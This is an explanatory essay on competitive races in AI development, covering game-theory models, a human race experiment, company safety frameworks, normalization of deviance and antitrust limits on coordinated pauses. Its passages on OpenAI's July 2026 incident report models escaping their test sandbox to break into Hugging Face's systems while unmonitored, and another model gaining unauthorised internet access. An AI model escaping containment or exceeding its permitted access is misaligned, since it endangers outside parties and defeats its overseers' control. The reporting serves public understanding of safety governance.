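A regulator's penalty solved the problem in the example, but a rule can also be useless or harmful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies this with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best choice. Each player either always develops safely, always develops unsafely, or starts safely and then copies the opponent's last move. Players earn a small reward in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Unsafe players avoid the cost of precautions and move *v* times as fast as safe ones, but with probability *r* they suffer a setback and lose everything.

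When the finish is near, the prize outweighs everything else, and two thresholds follow from simple arithmetic. If both players are safe, they share the prize. If both are unsafe, they share it *v* times as fast but each keeps it only with probability 1 − *r*. Safety is better for the pair if 1 > *v*(1 − *r*), that is, if

*r* > 1 − 1/*v*

For safety to spread by imitation, it must do better on average against a mixture of opponents. A safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe player and half against an unsafe one, in both cases multiplied by *v*(1 − *r*). Safety therefore spreads only if ½ > 1½ × *v*(1 − *r*), that is, if

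*r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, players come to choose safety on their own if the risk of a setback is above 78%, so a rule changes nothing. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off safe but tend to become unsafe, so regulation helps. Below 33%, they do better on average by taking the risk, so a rule that stops them does more harm than good. With more competitors, the 78% threshold rises, because it becomes more likely that at least one player is unsafe and wins the prize.

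In a long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the distant prize, and safe strategies mostly win without outside intervention. Han and colleagues find some conditions under which players are so cautious that less monitoring would raise their average payoff. AI development has features of both long and short races, because developers earn large revenues from each generation of models and also expect an enormous prize later.

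The advice to leave low-risk races alone is based on a measure of welfare that includes only the racers' average payoff. Han and colleagues also try a version in which the racers share the setback, and the thresholds for a short race stay the same, but that version also leaves out harm to the public. If an accident also harmed people outside the race, safety would be worth enforcing at a lower risk than 33%.

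A rule can fail for a different reason when several firms contribute to the same product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a second company that adapts its model for a particular use. When the regulator sets a low safety minimum for the second company, the developer sometimes invests less in safety, and the product ends up less safe than with no rule. Well-placed minimums can raise both safety and the two companies' payoffs. The result concerns partners rather than rivals, but some AI companies are both, since many products run on another company's model.

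### People playing the race

Almost all of this is theory, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the same game with 471 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the opponent did. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending at each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

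The winner could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held up. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60% (both groups chose Unsafe in about 56% of rounds), and players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, didn't predict how they played. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe in 64% of rounds, a small to moderate difference.

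The best-supported result from the analyses the researchers had not planned is that players responded to each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent chose Unsafe as after an opponent chose Safe (a regression coefficient of 0.863). In a fuller model, the ratio falls to about 1.8 for players who had themselves just played Safe. In the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the ratio is about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

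The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead is associated with less Unsafe play in only one of the main specifications that include race position (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048), and only among pairs in which both players had just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is slightly positive. The game's rules may also have produced part of the effect. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could play Unsafe without risk, whereas a real company that is behind can still face lawsuits and scandals.

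Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the data and found that winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This is consistent with the idea that falling behind encourages risk, since Unsafe moves were the fastest way to get ahead. They also compared the players with an evolutionary model of the game. At its main setting, the model predicts Unsafe play in 99%, 98% and 2% of rounds at the three levels of maximum risk, from lowest to highest. People played Unsafe far less often than the model predicted when the risk was low, and far more often when it was high. Fernández Domingos and Han get closer to the observed pattern by adding a lot of random behaviour to the model.

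Language models are cheaper than human players and can play thousands of races. Pham and colleagues tested seven of them. Over the first five rounds, average Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, against 56% for people. The human players between them used all eleven patterns of play that the researchers identified. Most of the models kept to a few, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of the eleven. In a separate check, a small open model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A plausible sequence of moves is therefore poor evidence that a model understood the race, and even weaker evidence that it resembles a company.

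The human players also differed from companies. Each made decisions alone for about twenty minutes, with a few pounds at stake. They had no customers, employees or regulators, and no way to make promises. Their setbacks hurt nobody else. Most importantly, every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful than they would be without it. It does suggest that even strangers with little at stake tend to become careless when their rivals are. The same habit could make restraint spread, and the strategy of starting safely and then copying the opponent relies on this.

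### Whether safety really costs speed

All these models assume that being careful slows a developer down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by only half a unit, the runner-up would have to give up twice as much safety to overtake, and a leader with the same lead could keep twice the safety level. If safety didn't lower the score at all, the leader could be as careful as it liked.

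Safety work probably puts a developer at less of a disadvantage than the models imply, partly because some of it makes the product better. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, points out that teams need their systems to be safe in some respects for them to work in the real world. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants one that follows instructions and doesn't delete files, so improving this also helps a developer compete for customers. Some precautions also slow development less than they appear to. Forecasters expect Anthropic's six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

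Askell and colleagues argue that developers have economic reasons to make their products safe. Customers avoid products they know are unsafe or pay less for them, and accidents damage a company's reputation and lead to lawsuits and regulation. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure. Being first may not be worth much in AI, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) note in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that the incentives of firms, governments and users can produce cooperation on safety and standards as well as races. Many people in companies also care about more than profit. Askell and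 colleagues treat firms as purely profit-seeking only to examine a bad case, and they warn that describing firms this way can help make it true.

They reply that each of these incentives is weaker in AI than in older industries. Customers can't inspect a neural network, and even its developer may not know how it will fail. Much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. A biased tool for deciding who gets bail, for example, hurts defendants rather than the court that bought it. Liability is limited to what a company owns, so the company has little financial reason to distinguish between an accident that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition on similar grounds. Without liability or regulation, a company that pays for safeguards against misuse may not recover the cost.

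As Askell and colleagues point out, the argument about racing also applies when safety work speeds up development, as long as other uses of the same staff and computers would speed it up more. A firm will do the safety work that pays for itself whether or not it has rivals, and competition puts pressure on any safety work beyond that.

Suppose we change Armstrong's model so that, because of customers and courts, a team gains no speed by cutting safety below 0.5. A leader ahead by 0.2, facing a rival with enmity of 1, can then hold a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.2, because a rival that cuts to 0.5 still can't catch up. A law that forbids everyone to go below 0.5 has the same result. The race still reduces safety, but not below 0.5.

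The protection such a floor gives depends on which precautions it includes. It probably includes reliability in everyday use, because customers notice failures quickly. It is less likely to include tests for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because those tests take time, few customers would pay more for them, and they mostly protect people who aren't customers.

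## How safety practices spread between rival developers

Although customers give developers little reason to test for dangers such as biological weapons, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all published policies on severe risks. Recent laws and promises to governments explain part of this, but developers also copy one another.

### The race to the top

In what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes the others to match it. His main example is recruitment. He writes that many candidates have joined Anthropic because of a practice it was known for, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar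 effect.

It makes sense that recruits would have more influence than customers. A company may never learn why a customer went elsewhere, but it hears the reason when a recruit turns down a job offer over a safety practice, and the recruit probably knows enough about AI development to judge that practice.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but doubts that what candidates say is an accurate signal. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they have a reason to praise its practices whatever attracted them, and rivals may then overestimate how much a practice matters to recruits. Insincere praise can still lead rivals to adopt a practice, since they respond to what they hear. But a company that adopts a practice to attract staff can drop it if it finds that the practice doesn't help with recruitment.

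Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks raising rivals to that level does little to make up for a faster race.

Some of the evidence that developers copy each other comes from their own documents. A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges that two of the company's internal documents, the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, parallel Anthropic's updated policy. Another footnote credits Meta's framework with helping to shape OpenAI's criteria for deciding which dangers to track. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) credits METR with first proposing policies of this kind. A company has little reason to give its rivals undeserved credit, so these acknowledgements are good evidence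 that practices spread. They don't establish why OpenAI adopted other organizations' ideas. It may have responded to pressure from recruits, and it may also have found adapting a rival's work easier than starting from nothing.

### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework. By the time OpenAI rewrote it in April 2025, Meta had a framework too. California and the EU have since made such frameworks part of their rules for frontier developers.

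The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk, and one with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. In biology, a High model could help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could create a threat without human help if connected to laboratory equipment.

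Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version that rarely refuses requests, to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model. It can follow these tests with slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks on the model by human experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

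In May 2026, OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new legal requirements. The company described the older document as still "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The two documents include much the same tests but otherwise differ.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
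| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | Three tiers; for biology and cyberattacks, the upper two closely match High and Critical |
| Promised response | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | No release while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |

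In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules would deal with them. A year later, OpenAI included a closely related danger, harmful manipulation, in its document for regulators, though it described its approach as exploratory.

Two companies can both have frameworks that promise very different things. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. Coggins and colleagues went further, stating in the title of a 2025 paper that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". That is harsh, since OpenAI does promise safeguards and a halt, but the company itself decides when a model has crossed a threshold and which safeguards are sufficient.

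### If a rival proceeds without safeguards

The 2025 framework also covers the possibility that another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote when it announced the new version, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and then meet three conditions:

- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
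- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change;
- its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the danger one more model adds to what already exists. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents less harm, but OpenAI still bears the burden of its safeguards.

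Suppose we could score safeguards out of ten. Two developers with clauses like OpenAI's score eight, and a third releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score three. Under the last condition, the first two may drop to four, but neither may go below three. Companies with such a clause therefore can't keep undercutting each other, but the least careful developer still sets the minimum for all of them.

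Each company assesses for itself whether it meets the condition on overall risk. The condition is also weaker than it looks if several companies apply it separately, because each may correctly conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to the danger, even though the combined effect of their decisions is large.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In its favour, the clause requires OpenAI to announce a retreat that a company under pressure might otherwise make quietly. But a rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group takes into account the "baseline risk" from other developers' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions seem to apply only to a formal change in requirements, so weak practice elsewhere may influence a release more easily through this judgement.

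### How small departures become routine

A company can also lower its standards without invoking any clause. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. In the years before the space shuttle broke apart, engineers saw erosion in the rubber seals of its booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. By the night before the last launch, engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe, when those who wanted to launch should have had to prove that it was safe.

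Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this kind of drift:

- pressure to produce;
- treating past success as proof of safety;
- divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from the people who decide;
- regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee.

They find all four in AI development. They also argue that where no mature safety standard exists, common practice in the industry becomes the standard. If so, developers that copy one another can spread lax practices as easily as good ones.

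An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 seems to fit this account. During internal tests of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models escaped from the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Past success may have made OpenAI overconfident, or the company may simply have misjudged a new system.

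The paper's historical evidence has a similar weakness. Its three main cases (Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes) all ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organisations under the same pressures avoid one, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found such drift in every industry it covered, from rail to healthcare, but this doesn't establish how often drift leads to an accident. Researchers who resigned from AI companies in protest over safety have described standards eroding, but they are not a representative sample of staff.

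Barkett and colleagues propose a test. If companies are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new information about safety. If standards are drifting, changes should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses about rivals should become more entrenched.

OpenAI's record is mixed. The 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework introduced the clause about rivals, and OpenAI's reasons for the revision included more frequent releases and the growing number of frontier developers, which looks like drift. But the revision also made AI self-improvement a separate tracked danger, which looks more like learning. The governance framework of May 2026 was a response to legislation, which the test doesn't cover. In August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite of the Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face incident and evidence that its Astra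 model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The timing suggests learning, although a rewrite that follows an accident can still loosen the rules.

The August announcement also came later than OpenAI had planned. In 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, but the company was still linking to the 2025 version of the framework.

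Outsiders can struggle to establish even basic facts about such changes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Which practices spread

Amodei's mechanism should work better for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can easily adopt. Recruits can't praise a precaution they haven't heard of, and a rival will copy a report format more readily than a measure that slows its research. OpenAI's experience fits this.

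| Practice | Main cost | What led OpenAI to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for choosing which dangers to track | Staff time | Partly Meta's example |
| Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Staff time | Probably Anthropic's example, which OpenAI acknowledges as a parallel |
| Monitoring of models during training and use | About 20% more computing | Its own incident and Astra's abilities |
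| A pause in training | Lost time | Its own incident and Astra's abilities |

The monitoring system checks every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. According to Constantin, OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. The company also paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the growing risks to the incident and to Astra, and did not say it slowed down to follow a rival's example.

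Four practices at one company are weak evidence for a general rule, and they differ in more than cost. The two expensive measures were also urgent, because OpenAI had just lost control of a model. Still, the four practices suggest that a company may accept costs after an accident that it might not accept just to follow a competitor's good example.

### How rivals answered Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining its next model is a harder test of the race to the top, because a delay is visible but expensive. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. If the race to the top works even when restraint is expensive, rivals should feel pressure to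 make comparable sacrifices.

OpenAI responded within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also proposed shared safety standards, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). But they said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Neither that article nor *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI matched Anthropic's delay or its release pause.

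So far, rival developers have been quicker to share the concern than to delay their own training. But a few days is too short a time to judge, since a company might need weeks to reschedule a large training run. OpenAI had also slowed down before Anthropic did, and could reasonably say that it had already taken its turn. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported its pause in August, more than three months before Anthropic's delay, and Lotz describes another delay in September, after an internal model gained unauthorised access to the internet.

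That order of events also makes it hard to tell who influenced whom. OpenAI used "pacing" in the title of its August post, before Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier in the autumn. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI in November, or both companies may have been reacting to the same alarming advances. The evidence of copying would be clearer if a developer that had suffered no incident of its own made a costly delay and cited a rival's restraint as the reason.

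In September, Sam Altman said that shifting attention to safety would mean giving something up but would be worth it to maintain confidence in US developers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). How much a company gives up also depends on its circumstances. That month, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company in that position may give up less by postponing a training run, because it can use the same computers to serve paying customers.

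Siddiqui also reports that Altman told staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "collective action among frontier labs", combined with government measures to change their incentives. Under either proposal, a company that delayed would lose less ground to its rivals.

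## Agreements between developers and the limits of antitrust law

Developers that want to slow down together have to agree on how, and US courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors. Some other forms of cooperation carry much less legal risk, and rival developers already practise several.

### What rivals already do together

The industry's main standing body for safety is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI was not a member, nor was any Chinese developer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the Forum has an AI Safety Fund that supports independent research, and that in March 2025 it announced a voluntary arrangement for members to share information with each other. Very few details of this arrangement are public, so outsiders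 can't tell how often one member has warned another of a danger, or whether a warning has ever changed a release.

Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks that the Forum is useful for general principles, joint policy statements and some information sharing, but that closer technical work requires companies to deal with each other directly. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025, when each ran its own internal tests on the other's models. Each company could look for failures that its rival's tests had missed. But they tested only models that were already public, so the results came too late to affect the decisions to release them.

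Developers could cooperate further without slowing down. Felstead suggests that they could tell each other about accidents and near misses, pool computing power so that smaller companies can afford thorough tests, and jointly build models used only for safety research. Unlike a joint pause, none of these measures requires a company to hold back a product because a rival has a problem.

### Coordinated pausing

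Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published the most developed plan for a joint pause in 2023. It makes a pause depend on test results instead of a date, and Felstead sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
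3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models and research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and developers add safeguards.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose company A finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If A acts alone, it holds the model back while B and C carry on with models that can probably do the same. Under the third step, B and C stop too, so A doesn't fall behind. Companies should then be more willing to look hard for dangerous capabilities, since finding one no longer gives rivals the lead.

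The third step also creates problems. A company that is behind could report a failure in order to stop the leader, which is a good reason to have an outsider run the tests. Somebody also has to decide which models are "similar", and a developer whose model has passed every test will probably argue that its model isn't.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes developers stop. In the first, developers promise nothing and pause only because of public pressure. Such pressure failed in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no company could be confident the others would pause too.

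In the second version, developers sign a contract with each other. They promise to have a third party test their models, to notify the other signatories of any failure, and to pause until they meet the thresholds. In the third, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause whenever the auditor reports a failure by its own model or a rival's. In the fourth, the law requires developers to pause.

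### What US antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds of agreement, mainly those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, or in themselves. Such agreements are so likely to harm competition that courts don't examine the effects of each one or consider any justification.

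Both tests apply only if there is an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that companies do not break Section 1 merely by acting alike. A developer that pauses on its own is therefore fairly safe, even if a rival then decides to do the same.

It can be hard to tell a company's own decision from an agreement with a competitor. OpenAI's charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own, but the other company would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help. Carrying out the promise could then amount to an agreement between competitors to restrict output. The charter gives so little detail about when the promise applies that the promise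 may never matter.

A joint pause has the form of an output restriction, since competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that such restrictions are ordinarily illegal per se. But it applied the rule of reason because sports teams must agree on some rules to play each other at all.

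Developers could try a similar argument, that AI needs common safety rules to be a viable product. This is hard to argue while the same companies sell so much AI without a joint pause. They could also argue that courts have too little experience with safety pauses to condemn them without a full examination. Felstead lists such inexperience as another reason courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule. Even if developers succeeded, they would only get a full examination, and the NCAA lost its case after getting one.

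Under the rule of reason, joint safety testing should be much easier to defend than a pause. Until 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had guidelines recognising that collaboration between competitors can make products cheaper, better or quicker to reach the market. In a 2023 regulation, the European Commission gave similar reasons for allowing joint research. Developers can use these reasons to defend testing each other's models, but less easily to defend a pause, because a pause delays products.

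Developers would probably want to defend an agreement to pause AI development on safety grounds, and the main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession.

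AI developers might persuade a court that their case differs from the engineers'. Felstead suggests that a judge could be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that depends on test results, because the risks from frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have no dealings with the companies. But this is a difference of degree, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. A stronger argument is that the pause would be limited. The engineers banned price competition on all projects indefinitely, whereas a pause under Alaga and Schuett's scheme would cover only models with a particular danger and would end when developers had dealt with it.

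### Why an effective pause looks like a cartel

In a pause, as in an ordinary cartel, each member gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. Members therefore need clear commitments, a way to monitor each other and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work would also prove an illegal agreement. A signed commitment establishes that the companies agreed, rules about notice and verification show what they agreed to, and penalties make it hard to claim that each company was free to decide for itself.

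The versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme illustrate the trade-off. The legal assessments in the table are Felstead's.

| Version | Do rivals make an agreement? | Position under Section 1 | Would the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | No | Little risk | Probably not, because nobody has promised anything |
| Pausing agreement | Yes, in a contract | High risk of being illegal per se | More likely, if rivals can check compliance and punish cheating |
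| Common auditor | Not directly, but their promises depend on each other | Uncertain, with a better case for the rule of reason | More likely, if every leading developer signs |
| Legal requirement | No, they obey the law | No violation | Most likely, but only where the law applies |

The common auditor is the hardest version to classify. No developer makes a promise to a rival, and an independent auditor who applies objective tests has little room to favour anyone. But when one company's model fails, another company stops work, much as it would under a direct agreement. A court could infer from the matching contracts that the developers had agreed with each other.

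Felstead raises the possibility of treating the auditor as a body that sets technical standards, because a federal law requires courts to apply the rule of reason to such bodies when they develop standards. That protection might cover writing the tests, but it is less clear that it would cover an order to stop work, since standards usually specify how to make a product rather than when to stop making it.

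Legal risk can discourage developers from cooperating even if they would eventually win in court, because their lawyers might advise against a defensible agreement just to avoid years of litigation. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can all bring antitrust cases, and private parties bring most of them. Successful plaintiffs can recover treble damages, or three times their loss. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, their loss would be $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million.

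### How the proposal became a lawsuit

These questions were mostly theoretical until 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote in its essay *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said a credible pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Later that month, Felstead warned that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such an agreement, even if the companies could verify compliance.

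In July, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Concern about AI escaping human control was growing, partly because OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face that month.

On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic and its rivals had to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed that day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Musk runs SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot.

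Amodei recognised the legal problem and thought it would help if the US government mediated between the companies. At a minimum, he wrote, the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

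Amodei and Altman may not have been disagreeing about the law. Companies can probably compare safety tests without an antitrust exemption, while agreeing on how fast to release models would be much riskier legally. But neither man clearly made that distinction in public, which gave potential plaintiffs an opportunity to sue.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, in breach of Section 1. They are seeking treble damages, a jury trial and a court order against the alleged agreement.

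*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

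The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. If courts accept this reasoning, a company will create evidence against itself by openly asking whether a safety agreement is legal. That would discourage the public discussion that a widely trusted agreement needs.

The central issue is probably whether the companies made an agreement. Several executives said AI should advance more slowly, but the statements Stan and Fortune describe don't include a schedule, a limit on training or a promise to delay a particular model. The companies could argue that they endorsed a goal and that each remained free to decide what to do about it. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more than the essay does because it confirms that rivals worked together privately, though that work may have been limited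 to safety methods.

Proving a loss would be difficult too. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions, so they would need to show that the companies would otherwise have offered better models. They sued six days after Amodei's essay, which left little time for any slowdown to affect a product. They might find it easier to win an order against future coordination than damages for past harm.

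The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies determine its safety. He shares some of the developers' stated fears but thinks government should deal with them.

News coverage up to early December reports no ruling in the case. Six US companies signed the White House Accord eleven days after the plaintiffs filed the case, so some coordination has continued with government involvement.

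A company can still slow down alone with little risk under Section 1, as Anthropic did in November when it delayed its next training run. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had concluded from the company's securities filing that it would accept outside evaluators on its own but would otherwise pace development only if the whole industry did. The delay went further than that, but it is compatible with Anthropic making small sacrifices alone and larger ones only with others. The plaintiffs might describe it as part of the alleged agreement, but that is harder to argue because OpenAI has not announced a matching delay.

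### Whether the law should change

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations. The difference matters because companies allowed to discuss tests would not necessarily be allowed to agree on release dates.

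The Trump administration's phrase "moat-digging" suggests that the companies want to protect their position from competitors. The FTC chair was also sceptical. Fortune reports that Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

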